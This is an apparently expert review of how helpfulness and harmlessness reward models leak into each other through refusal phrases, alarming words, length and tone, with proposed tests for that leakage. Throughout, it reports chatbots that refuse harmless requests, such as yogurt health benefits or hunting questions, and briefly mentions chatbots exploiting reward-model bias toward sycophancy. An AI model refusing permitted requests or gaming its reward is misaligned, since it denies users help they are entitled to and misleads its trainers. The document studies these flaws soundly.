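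Classification accuracy fell by 11 points in the second round, when the researchers began adding their own red-team prompts. This may be because topic predicted safety well in the first round's public datasets and less well afterwards. The answers also came from a different chatbot by then, so the accuracies alone aren't enough to confirm this explanation.

Dai and colleagues plot the reward and cost of each answer in the first round's test data, coloured by the annotators' safety labels. The answers form two clusters, with safe ones at low cost and unsafe ones at high cost. Like the 95.62% figure, this shows that the cost model learned to classify answers by safety. It doesn't show that the reward model ignores safety, because that depends on how rewards differ between the clusters for equally helpful answers. Nothing made the first-round reward model's scores comparable across prompts,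 either, so part of the pattern across prompts may be arbitrary.

More informative plots show how the reward and cost of the chatbot's answers changed during training. Before training, about half the answers had a cost below zero, the safe side. The first two rounds mainly lowered the cost, and the third raised the reward while most answers stayed below zero cost. The two scores must therefore differ in some useful way, because if the cost were a copy of the reward, with or without its sign reversed, any change in one would have come with a change of the same size in the other. Human judges confirmed the overall improvement. The share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the chatbot's ratings rose for both helpfulness and harmlessness. However, these results don't rule out that one score partly reflects the quality the other is meant to measure.

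### Separate labels compared with one overall preference

To test whether separating the criteria helps, Dai and colleagues had annotators give a single overall preference on the first round's answers. They trained one reward model on those preferences and used it in standard reinforcement learning. The chatbot became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

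The annotators agreed less with each other, as described earlier, and less with the researchers. The researchers checked 10% of each batch, and their agreement with the annotators dropped from at least 90% to below 80%. Separate judgements also took some preparation. The team found that annotators could have trouble with "artificially decoupled" criteria and wrote two guides to explain them.

The experiment changed the question put to annotators, the number of models, the use of safety labels and the training algorithm all at once. Its result supports the whole method but doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having two models. The experiment lacked a control, a pooled model trained on the same separate labels. If the pooled model matched the two-model system, the benefit would come from the annotation, and if it did worse, the difference would measure interference.

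### What the classification term contributes

Dai and colleagues also tried using an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost, which improved harmlessness much less than the cost model did. A classifier learns nothing from comparisons of two unsafe answers, so if a chatbot produces mostly unsafe answers, the classifier's output may do little to show which ones are less bad.

The paper has less direct evidence on the opposite change, dropping the classification term. Dai and colleagues point out that without this term and without updates to λ, the method reduces to subtracting a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward. They tried seven multiples from 0.01 to 100, and those of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 worked better but still did worse than Safe RLHF. As the paper writes the formula, though, these runs still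 use the full cost model, so they are evidence for adjusting λ during training but don't establish what the classification term does to the cost scores.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chatbots of that name, provides a more direct ablation. It compares safety reward models trained with and without an extra loss for telling safe answers from unsafe ones. The extra loss raised the share of unsafe answers that scored below 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, while barely improving ranking accuracy, from 63.7% to 64.5%. Even the larger gain is hard to interpret, because a ranking loss doesn't determine where 0.5 should lie. Moving the threshold for the model trained without the extra loss might have caught many of the same answers, and the ablation results don't include how many safe answers either version would have flagged.

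Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the comparisons in the Safe RLHF loss can overwhelm the safety labels, because a prompt with k answers has k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. A safe answer could then receive a positive cost just for being slightly more harmful than other safe answers.

This count doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues give, which includes both answers' safety labels for every pair. With six answers, there are 15 pairwise terms and 30 classification terms, and the ratio is the same for any number of answers. Consistent labels also don't force a tradeoff between classifying answers correctly and ranking them correctly, because a sufficiently flexible model can give every unsafe answer a positive cost and every safe one a negative cost, and still rank the answers correctly within each group.

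Pandit and colleagues show safe answers with positive costs, but, as they also suggest, these costs may have more to do with alarming words in the text. Their remedy is a classifier trained only on safety labels. This removes the pairwise term, in which the topic cancels, and keeps only the kind of term in which the topic has an effect, so it does not protect against leakage from the topic.

### What disentangled scores would be

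Separate training is meant to produce disentangled scores. On a request for bomb instructions, a refusal is safer but less useful than a full answer, so two perfect models should give scores that move in opposite directions. Statistical independence, where knowing an answer's helpfulness score would reveal nothing about its harmlessness score, is therefore the wrong standard of disentanglement for these objectives.

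Scores can also be uncorrelated when each model has learned features of the other's objective. Suppose the helpfulness score is fluency − refusal and the harmlessness score is fluency + refusal, where fluency and refusal are independent and have equal variance. The correlation is exactly zero because the positive contribution from fluency cancels the negative one from refusal, even though the harmlessness model rewards fluency.

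A better definition is that each score follows its own label when the other label stays fixed. Take a pair of answers, A and B. Let h be +1 if annotators found A more helpful and −1 if they found B more helpful, and let s be +1 or −1 in the same way for harmlessness. Then fit

log-odds that the reward model prefers A = α × h + β × s

A large α means the reward model has learned helpfulness. A β of zero means that, among pairs with the same helpfulness label, the harmlessness label does not affect its choice. The same test applies to the cost model with the labels swapped.

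Fitting β requires dual-labelled data, and the informative comparison is between pairs whose labels agree and pairs whose labels disagree. The table shows three hypothetical reward models, assuming equal numbers of each kind of pair.

| Reward model | Accuracy where labels agree | Accuracy where labels disagree | Overall accuracy | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows helpfulness only | 78% | 78% | 78% | 0 |
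| Also favours safer answers | 88% | 68% | 78% | 0.62 |
| Also favours more harmful answers | 68% | 88% | 78% | −0.62 |

All three would appear identical in the table of accuracies from Safe RLHF, which compares each model only with its own labels.

Labelling mistakes complicate the test. When both the helpfulness and harmlessness labels contradict the model, the harmlessness label is some evidence of which answer was really more helpful, because the two criteria are related. Under the assumptions used earlier to correct the disagreement rate in PKU-SafeRLHF, a model that always picked the truly more helpful answer would match about 77% of the helpfulness labels where the two labels agree and 84% where they disagree. The right baseline is therefore a gap of about seven or eight points, not zero. Repeated labels on some of the pairs would give a better estimate of this baseline. The two groups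 of pairs should also be similar in difficulty, since a model may do better on one group because its answers differ more.

Dai and colleagues released their data and training code, so researchers could run this test on Safe RLHF without collecting new labels. HH-RLHF doesn't allow this test, so most of the evidence there comes from comparing the scores.

### Strongly opposed scores

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Minjae Lee, Kyunghyun Cho and Sangdon Park, October 2026) reports such a comparison, using answers from Llama-2-7B after it had learned to imitate example answers but before any training for helpfulness or harmlessness. Besides the rank agreement mentioned at the start, the paper reports Spearman's correlation between the two rankings of all the answers. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

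| Prompts | Scores compared | Rank agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.652 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.657 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.351 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.431 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.191 |

The helpfulness and harmlessness scorers are reward models based on GPT-2 Large, one trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF and the other on the harmlessness half. The same two models scored the BeaverTails answers, so the second row tests them on prompts they were not trained on. The summarisation scores come from a classifier that detects unsupported content and a GPT-2 model trained on human comparisons of summaries.

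Lee, Cho and Park conclude that improving one objective in dialogue usually worsens the other. Real conflict could produce these correlations, but so could a single feature that raises one model's score and lowers the other's. Suppose each score is the sum of a refusal feature and an unrelated part of its own. If refusal accounts for 65% of the variance in both scores, and raises one while lowering the other, the correlation is −0.65.

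Scores on harmless requests can distinguish these explanations. Refusing to explain the health benefits of yogurt is less helpful than answering, but no safer, so a harmlessness model that scores the refusal higher is responding to the wording. The harmlessness scorer used here does reward refusals of that question.

The similarity of the first two rows also favours the single-feature explanation. Most HH-RLHF prompts are ordinary requests, while most BeaverTails prompts invite harmful responses. If real conflict were the main cause, the correlation should be clearly weaker on HH-RLHF, but the two values differ by only 0.005. The correlations are probably similar because the harmlessness model never trained on ordinary requests. The shared feature could be refusal, but it could just as well be length or tone.

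Differences between prompts may also contribute. For bell-shaped scores, a rank agreement of 43.6% corresponds to a Spearman correlation of −0.191, exactly the reported value, and the other rows match to within 0.02. This suggests that the paper compares every answer with every other, so most pairs are answers to different prompts. Pairwise training doesn't determine how scores should compare across prompts. For example, the two models' scores could be unrelated within each prompt, with a variance of 1, while on half of the prompts the harmlessness model adds 2 to every answer's score and the helpfulness model subtracts 2. The overall correlation would then be −0.5, even though the models don't tend to oppose each other when comparing answers to the same prompt. Sampling several answers per prompt and correlating the scores within each prompt would remove this effect.

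The near-zero correlation for summaries isn't evidence of disentangled scores either. It could arise because the criteria are unrelated, because the scorers are noisy, or because shared features cancel out, as in the fluency example.

### How developers have separated the signals

Meta trained separate helpfulness and safety reward models for Llama 2 because a single model might struggle with both objectives, but each model's training data covered both. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons and an equal amount of other data, drawn from Meta's safety comparisons and public datasets. The safety model trained on Meta's safety comparisons and the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, with about 10% helpfulness data mixed in. The two are therefore closer to models trained on pooled data in different ratios than to single-objective models.

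| Model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | HH-RLHF helpfulness | HH-RLHF harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model | 63.2% | 62.8% | 72.0% | 71.0% |
| Safety model | 56.2% | 64.5% | 55.4% | 74.7% |

Each model ranks pairs best on its own objective, which Meta attributes to the tension between the two objectives. Yet the helpfulness model comes within two points of the safety model on Meta's safety pairs. Neither model falls below 50% on the other's objective, unlike many models trained on one half of HH-RLHF, likely because Meta's models were trained on mixed data. The report gives no result for a single model trained on evenly pooled data, so the table can't show what Meta gained by training two.

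The safety model ranked 94.3% of pairs correctly when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9% when both were safe and 59.9% when both were unsafe. These last two groups make up 82% of Meta's safety data. *Llama 2* also reports that the 10% of helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe. For those pairs, annotators may well have chosen the more helpful answer. In that case, the safety labels partly reflect helpfulness, and a separately trained safety model would learn both objectives.

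During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially unsafe or the safety score was below 0.15, and otherwise used the helpfulness score. One answer in Meta's report explains how to set up a Ponzi scheme, and scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. The chatbot would receive 0.21 if the prompt were tagged but 0.98 if it were not, because 0.21 is above the cut-off. The cut-off caught 55% of unsafe answers on Meta's safety test set, and the rest would be scored for safety only if their prompts were tagged. The topic of the prompt therefore affects training through the choice of score, even if it doesn't affect the scores themselves.

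The Chinese company DeepSeek separated the signals further for its reasoning model, as it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

| | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 66,000 pairs of answers | Answers to 106,000 prompts, each labelled safe or unsafe |
| Loss | Pairwise | Classification of single answers |
| Text judged | Final summary only | Reasoning and summary |

DeepSeek had an earlier model judge each helpfulness pair four times, with the answers in random order, and kept only pairs with a clear difference. It also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers across the dataset, which removes differences in average length, a common source of leakage.

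Each prompt belongs to either the helpfulness or the safety dataset, and its answers receive only the corresponding score, so the two scores never conflict on the same answer. But they also don't penalize a bare refusal of a dangerous request for being unhelpful, or a harmful answer to a prompt in the helpfulness dataset for being harmful.

DeepSeek's training algorithm removes one effect of a question's topic on the scores. For each question, it samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the safety model adds the same amount to the score of every answer about weapons, the subtraction removes that amount. In Safe RLHF, it would still affect λ.

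OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-5, one that gives both scores to the same answer and multiplies them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, with

reward = h × s

An answer with s = 0 scores zero, however helpful it is. Under Safe RLHF's subtraction, by contrast, a high enough reward could offset a fixed cost. The product also favors more helpful refusals, because the helpfulness score counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safe alternative. If a bare refusal has h = 0.1 and a refusal with good alternatives has h = 0.6, both with s = 1, the second scores six times as high.

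Helpfulness in this sense includes part of what other developers call harmlessness. A test that holds the harmlessness label fixed could still show that the score rewards careful refusals. That result would reflect OpenAI's definition rather than a failure of training, because a score leaks only if it measures something its developers did not intend it to measure.

Yuan and colleagues compared this method with training the chatbot to refuse, keeping the model, the amount of safety training and the other data the same. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly benign or malicious ones. Among safe answers to malicious requests, average helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. This average leaves out unsafe answers, so it covers somewhat different prompts for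 each chatbot. The scale also gives partial credit for safety advice, which the training rewarded. Outside reviewers who did not see OpenAI's safety policy gave more independent support. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the new chatbot's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained one, and found the new chatbot's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

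## Leakage through prompt wording and answer style

Training a harmlessness model separately doesn't control which text features it uses to reproduce its labels. If most of the preferred answers in its training pairs apologise, it can rank most pairs correctly by giving apologies high scores. Refusal phrases, alarming words, length and general quality can leak into the scores the same way.

### Refusal phrases

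Chatbots usually decline dangerous requests in stock phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", so these phrases tend to go with the harmlessness label. *UNMASK* (2026), which describes a method of searching labelled text for shortcuts, reports that in the safety part of RewardBench 2, the odds of an answer being preferred were 161 times as high if it contained an apologetic refusal. Every answer with such a refusal had the same label. A model that detected only apologies would do well on pairs like these. The search covered only the labels, so it shows that the shortcut exists but doesn't show whether any reward model uses it.

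The shortcut in HH-RLHF is less clear-cut. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Carr and colleagues read a tenth of the answers labeled more harmless, about 4,200, and sorted them into three groups.

| What the preferred answer does | Share |
|---|---|
| Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and gives advice | 11.8% |
| Fails to answer, for example by misunderstanding, repeating the question or producing nonsense | 44.5% |
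| Gives a harmful answer that was less bad than the alternative | 43.7% |

Only one reader judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the labels clearly favour failures to answer far more often than considered refusals. A harmlessness model trained on them could learn to reward "I'm sorry, I don't understand" as much as "I'm sorry, I can't help with that". The team also trained chatbots on the dataset with DPO. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of answers from a GPT-2 Large chatbot trained on all of HH-RLHF, compared with 0.1% of answers from one trained on only the helpfulness half.

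This leakage raises harmlessness scores on prompts where refusing prevents no harm. For example, in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park trained chatbots with different weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness, using reward models trained on the two halves of HH-RLHF. When most of the weight was on harmlessness, the chatbots refused to answer questions such as what health benefits yogurt has. The harmlessness model used to train the chatbots gave these refusals good scores, but a second harmlessness model that was not used to train them penalised the refusals.

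The paper reports that one model gave a refusal a positive score and the other gave the same refusal a negative score. This alone proves little, because pairwise training doesn't fix the zero point of a model's scores. Comparing chatbots on the same prompts gives stronger evidence. On HH-RLHF, putting more weight on harmlessness eventually made the answers worse on both objectives, as measured by scoring models kept out of training. The extra weight led to refusals, which the second harmlessness model did not score as safer.

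Lee, Cho and Park's own example from BeaverTails casts some doubt on their view that the dataset is free of this problem because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. When asked which animals one can hunt for fun, the chatbot apologised and declined if all the weight was on harmlessness. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it listed game animals and advised the user to check local laws and get a licence. Hunting is legal in many places, so the second answer seems at least as good on harmlessness as the first.

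Apologies can also affect labels produced by language models, which did some of the labelling for PKU-SafeRLHF. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tests language models as safety judges by adding an apology, citations, or an offer to help with something else to answers, since these features often accompany safe answers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which cites this work, the largest effect was a 98% shift in safety preferences, with apologetic language as the main cause. The typical effect may be much smaller.

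In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) split the refusals in a safety dataset into a stock statement of refusal and the reason for it. Chatbots trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless prompts and stayed about as safe. The stock phrases therefore seem to add little safety, at least in chatbots, and they encourage the model to rely on superficial cues. The idea isn't specific to chatbots, so a developer could also remove stock phrases from the answers in harmlessness pairs before training a reward model.

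### Alarming words

Harmful requests contain many harmless words. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) argues that safety training links refusal to all of these words, so the model also refuses harmless prompts that share some of them.

HH-RLHF makes such links easy to learn because its two halves cover different subjects. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* reports that words such as "oregano" and "squash" are typical of the helpfulness half, while slurs and words about crime are typical of the harmlessness half. "Muslim" and "Jewish" are more common in the harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness prompts. Some of the red-team prompts are not harmful, such as a question about what the chatbot would write in alphabet soup.

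To test the effect of the identity terms, the team trained three small models, one on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, one on the full dataset, and one on the dataset with all prompts containing any of 50 such terms removed. They then measured refusals on XSTest, which contains both dangerous requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

| Starting model | Training data | Refusals of safe prompts | Refusals of unsafe prompts |
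|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 Large | All | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 Large | Filtered | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | All | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Filtered | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness half | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | All | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Filtered | 21.4% | 59.3% |

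Filtering lowered refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models. It also lowered refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so part of the improvement is a general drop in refusals. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which would also count a confused answer as a refusal.

The team put each of the 50 group terms into XSTest's prompts about discrimination. The GPT-2 Large chatbot trained on all of HH-RLHF refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% of those with "young" and 20% of those with "older". The prompts were otherwise the same, so the term must have caused the difference in refusals.

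As the previous section explained, an alarming word in the prompt can make any harmlessness model favour refusals more strongly, and it can also raise the cost that a Safe RLHF cost model assigns to every answer. Such a word in the answer can make that answer look harmful even when it is a warning.

Pandit and colleagues give examples of such errors by the Safe RLHF cost model. In one, a user writing a book with a jailbreak scene asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer is that this isn't realistic without a lockpick, and that one should wait or call a locksmith. The cost model gave it 0.80, and scores above zero mean unsafe. In another, a user wants sensitive information from government databases, and the answer is a refusal that describes social engineering as dangerous and unethical. It scored 0.70. In the second example, the alarming words seem to have raised the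 score more than the refusal lowered it, so two kinds of leakage can have opposite effects on the same score.

These are mild errors if the figures are raw costs. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a cost of 0.80 corresponds to a 69% probability that the answer is unsafe, and 0.70 to 67%.

The team found a much bigger problem in its larger tests, but alarming words probably did not cause it. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, the cost model caught all 534 unsafe answers but also flagged 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 57.8%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported at least 84% for each of their cost models. The two teams may have used different versions of the model or formatted the text differently. The model may also flag nearly everything simply because its zero point is in the wrong place, in which case a higher cut-off would correct many of the errors.

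The XSTest results also suggest that the cost model's cutoff between safe and unsafe answers, a score of zero, is in the wrong place. Pandit and colleagues scored the Safe RLHF chatbot's answers to 250 harmless and 200 harmful prompts. Human judges approved 221 of the answers to harmless prompts and 179 of the answers to harmful ones. If the paper's counts refer to answers classified as safe, the cost model's totals were 18 and 14, about 7% of each group. Both groups of prompts contain alarming words, so the test also needs a control group of harmless prompts without them.

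The rival cost model proposed by Pandit and colleagues did far better in all these tests. Trained on the same Safe RLHF data, it correctly classified 444 of the safe answers and 526 of the unsafe ones in the 1,000 examples. But it started from the chat version of Llama 2, which already had safety training, while the Safe RLHF cost model started from the original LLaMA. The two cost models therefore differ in their starting model as well as their loss.

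When the team trained a chatbot with their own cost model in place of the Safe RLHF one and kept the rest of the method, the share of answers that human judges called safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%, and the share that were both safe and helpful rose from 59.2% to 65.6%. An over-strict cost model can thus make a chatbot less safe as well as less helpful, perhaps because rating nearly every answer unsafe gives training little guidance about which ones to prefer.

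### Length and detail

People often prefer more detailed answers, so longer answers tend to be labeled more helpful. They may also tend to be labeled more harmful, because when annotators compare two harmful answers, the less harmful one is often likely to be shorter and vaguer. If separate models are trained on the two sets of labels, the helpfulness model could therefore raise its score for every extra sentence and the harmlessness model could lower its score, whatever the sentence contains. The two models would then disagree even about harmless answers such as recipes.

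*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports Spearman correlations between score and length on RewardBench 2 for two general-purpose reward models: 0.37 for a model from the Allen Institute for AI and 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B. A correction meant to remove the correlation did not transfer to this benchmark, and the Allen Institute model's correlation rose to 0.44.

Neither correlation measures bias, because longer answers may deserve their higher scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that scores rise with length when the extra words carry real information, and that the rise levels off beyond roughly 100 tokens (words or parts of words). It also cites work in which length was closely tied to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. A chatbot trained to exploit a reward model's bias toward one also showed more of the other. Removing the effect of length alone could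 therefore shift the bias to another trait.

The direction of the effect also depends on the data. *UNMASK* found that length and formatting were mainly associated with rejected answers in the part of RewardBench 2 that tests whether answers stay on topic. A model with a fixed preference for long answers would lose accuracy there and gain it elsewhere, and its overall accuracy could hide both effects.

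The same problem would affect any attempt to remove length from a cost model, because a longer answer to a request for bomb instructions usually contains more dangerous detail. It is more useful to compare two versions of an answer that give the same instructions, one of them padded with empty sentences.

### General answer quality

As with Meta's safety pairs, annotators who compare two harmless answers may pick the more polite, clearer or more useful one, and the harmlessness model then learns that preference. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, deliberately includes such pairs. GPT-4 rated the answers on a five-point scale, and one harmless answer could beat another. Human annotators agreed with 78.0% of *RMB*'s harmlessness labels, compared with 89.1% for the labels in RewardBench, which mostly separate refusals from harmful answers.

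In HH-RLHF, quality can count against an answer in the harmlessness comparisons. Many of the preferred answers were chosen because they were incoherent, so a model trained on them could learn that incoherent text is safe.

Pandit and colleagues illustrate their claim that comparisons can outweigh safety labels with two harmless answers, where they argue that ranking forces a false difference in cost. The first answer is very safe, with a cost of −0.9, and the second is slightly less safe, with cost C. With K safety labels and N comparisons that rank the second answer as more harmful, the part of the loss that depends on C is

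loss(C) = −N log σ(C + 0.9) − K log σ(−C)

If N is twice K, the minimum is at a C of about 0.1, so the cost model classifies a safe answer as unsafe.

The result depends on holding the first answer's cost at −0.9, but in real training both costs can change. Costs of −6 and −3 still classify both answers as safe and leave a larger gap between them. The loss, including the terms for the first answer's own safety labels, is then 0.15 for each of the K labels, compared with 1.71 at costs of −0.9 and 0.1. So the example doesn't show that ranking forces a safe answer to be classified as unsafe.

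Politeness can leak into the cost model when annotators compare two harmless answers. If they choose at random, the best-fitting cost gap between the answers is zero. If 70% of them choose the more polite answer, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The model then gives the less polite answer a cost 0.85 higher, in the same units it uses for harm.

#### Feature imprints

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, developed a way to measure how much each feature of a text adds to its score. They had GPT-4 Turbo check the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were the intended ones, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 were possible sources of leakage, such as eloquence, positive tone and refusal. They then fitted

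score = α + β₁ × (feature 1) + β₂ × (feature 2) + … + error

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The number α is the same for both texts in a pair, so differences between prompts drop out. Each β, called a feature imprint, estimates how much the score changes when that feature is present and the others stay the same.

They applied this to two small reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on summaries, answers to web questions and synthetic instructions, and the other on the same data plus HH-RLHF.

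| Feature | Imprint without HH-RLHF | Imprint with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Eloquence | 1.40 | 0.81 |

Both models' scores cover a range of about 14 points, so the imprints are roughly comparable. The model in the first column had no safety training, yet it scored harmless texts 0.85 lower than harmful ones whose other features were the same, which is a plain case of leakage. Training on HH-RLHF reversed this and weakened the effect of eloquence without removing it.

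The second model was trained on both halves of HH-RLHF, so these figures describe a pooled model. The method would also work on separate models. A large helpfulness imprint on a cost model, with harmlessness held constant, would be leakage as defined in the previous section. The results would still depend on GPT-4 Turbo's judgement of each feature, and Revel and colleagues found that other language models sometimes judged the features differently.

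The second model disagreed with the human label on 26% of the pairs. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance, but much of it may come from poor labels. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Where it did find one, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that both reward models, trained independently of each other, ranked as the label did, but on only 34% of those that both ranked the opposite way.

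They also had another language model, Mistral 7B, change the tone of about 1,600 pairs without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. (The paper's text gives the second figure for the preferred answer, but its formula uses the rejected one.) These effects are small, and many pairs had such similar scores that almost any rewriting could have reversed their order.

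#### Rankings of reward models

Zhou and colleagues tested 19 models, some of them chatbots acting as judges, on more than 18,000 pairs. Among the top ten, the rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of −0.57, which they take as evidence of a trade-off. For example, Starling-RM-34B got 77.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 79.5% of the harmlessness pairs right, while Eurus-RM-7B got 81.8% and 69.3%. If reward models mainly measured general quality, those that were good at judging helpfulness would also be good at judging harmlessness.

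Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between the two pairwise accuracies in the paper's main results is about 0.7, so models that judged helpfulness better usually judged harmlessness better too. Selecting the top ten models can itself produce the negative correlation seen among them, because a model that is weak on one objective gets into that group only if it is strong on the other.

The correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness scores also depends on the test format. For the ten models with the best overall scores, it is about 0.1 when they choose between two answers and −0.7 when they pick the best of several. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contributes a lot to the negative correlation because it has the best helpfulness score of the ten and the worst harmlessness score. Zhou and colleagues note that chatbots sometimes give a neutral verdict on harmful material because of their own safety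 rules, which lowers their harmlessness accuracy even if they can recognise harm.

Even a reliable negative correlation across models would not show that helpfulness affects any one model's harmlessness score. Showing that requires tests that change the text given to a single model.

### Testing a model for leakage

The simplest check for leakage is to train baselines on only part of the text. An answer-only baseline is a reward model trained on the same pairs without the prompts. Suppose it ranks 72% of the harmlessness pairs correctly and the full model ranks 74%. The answers alone are then enough to get 22 of the full model's 24 percentage points above chance. A prompt-only baseline can't rank pairs, because both answers have the same prompt, but it can predict safety labels. If it predicts them almost as accurately as a cost model does, the cost model's accuracy is weak evidence that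 its scores depend on the answers.

Baselines show which shortcuts are available in the data. A researcher can test whether a trained model uses them by putting the same two answers after different prompts, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" and "Yes, that would work". The table gives invented results for three harmlessness models. Each figure is the refusal's score minus the other answer's score.

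| What the model responds to | "Can I swap butter for oil?" | "Can I kill a frozen program this way?" | "Can I poison someone this way?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Refusal phrases | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alarming words in the prompt | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The three models are indistinguishable on the third prompt alone, and red-team datasets consist mainly of prompts like that one. The first prompt shows the preference for refusal phrases, and the second shows the sensitivity to alarming words. For a cost model, the researcher should also check that the refusal's cost is below zero after every prompt.

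Measuring the effects of length and tone requires rewrites that keep the content fixed. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) describes a useful design that compares two rewrites with each other instead of comparing one with the original. In one test the two versions have the same content but different lengths, and in another they differ in how well they keep to the topic. A good reward model should give similar scores in the first test and different scores in the second. Because the rewriting model leaves its own style on both versions, that style can't explain a difference in their scores. Someone still has to check that the rewrites preserve the meaning, especially in safety data, where the rewriting model may soften a dangerous instruction.

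#### Partial correlation

Partial correlation needs no new text, only scores and a record of which answers refuse. It estimates how strongly two scores would still be related among answers that are alike in a third respect. Write r(H, S) for the correlation between the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, and r(H, F) and r(S, F) for the correlation of each score with refusal. Then

partial correlation = [r(H, S) − r(H, F) × r(S, F)] / √[(1 − r(H, F)²) × (1 − r(S, F)²)]

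Suppose the two scores have a correlation of −0.65, close to the values for the HH-RLHF reward models in the previous section. Suppose also that refusal correlates at −0.80 with helpfulness and 0.75 with harmlessness, two figures invented for this example. The numerator of the partial correlation is then −0.65 + 0.60 = −0.05, and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.4375), or about 0.40. The partial correlation is about −0.13, so refusal would account for most of the apparent opposition between the scores.

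The partial correlation depends on how accurately the researcher detects refusals. If detection errors shrink both correlations with refusal by a tenth, to −0.72 and 0.675, the partial correlation becomes −0.32. A crude search for "sorry" could therefore leave a negative correlation that seems unrelated to refusal. As with the raw correlation, the scores should come from several answers to each prompt.

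#### When refusal is the right answer

The main objection to these tests is that refusal is often the correct harmless answer. If a user asks for bomb instructions and one answer complies while the other refuses, a perfect harmlessness model will rank them exactly as a refusal detector would. Controlling for refusal would then remove almost everything the model had correctly learned. If a developer trained away all sensitivity to refusal, the model would no longer rank the refusal above the instructions.

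The partial correlation of −0.13 could have two explanations for the same reason. The models may be responding to stock phrases, or correctly to the difference between refusing and complying. Calculating the correlation separately for harmless and harmful prompts helps distinguish the two. On harmless prompts, such as the yogurt question, any part of the harmlessness score that depends on whether the answer is a refusal is leakage.

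Comparing two safe answers to a harmful prompt, one that refuses in stock phrases and one that explains the refusal without them, shows whether a model's scores depend on harm or on wording. Kim and Kim's way of splitting refusals would produce such pairs. If the scores depend on harm, the two answers should score about equally, and both well above an answer that complies. If the explained refusal scores close to the compliant answer, the model is responding to the stock phrases.
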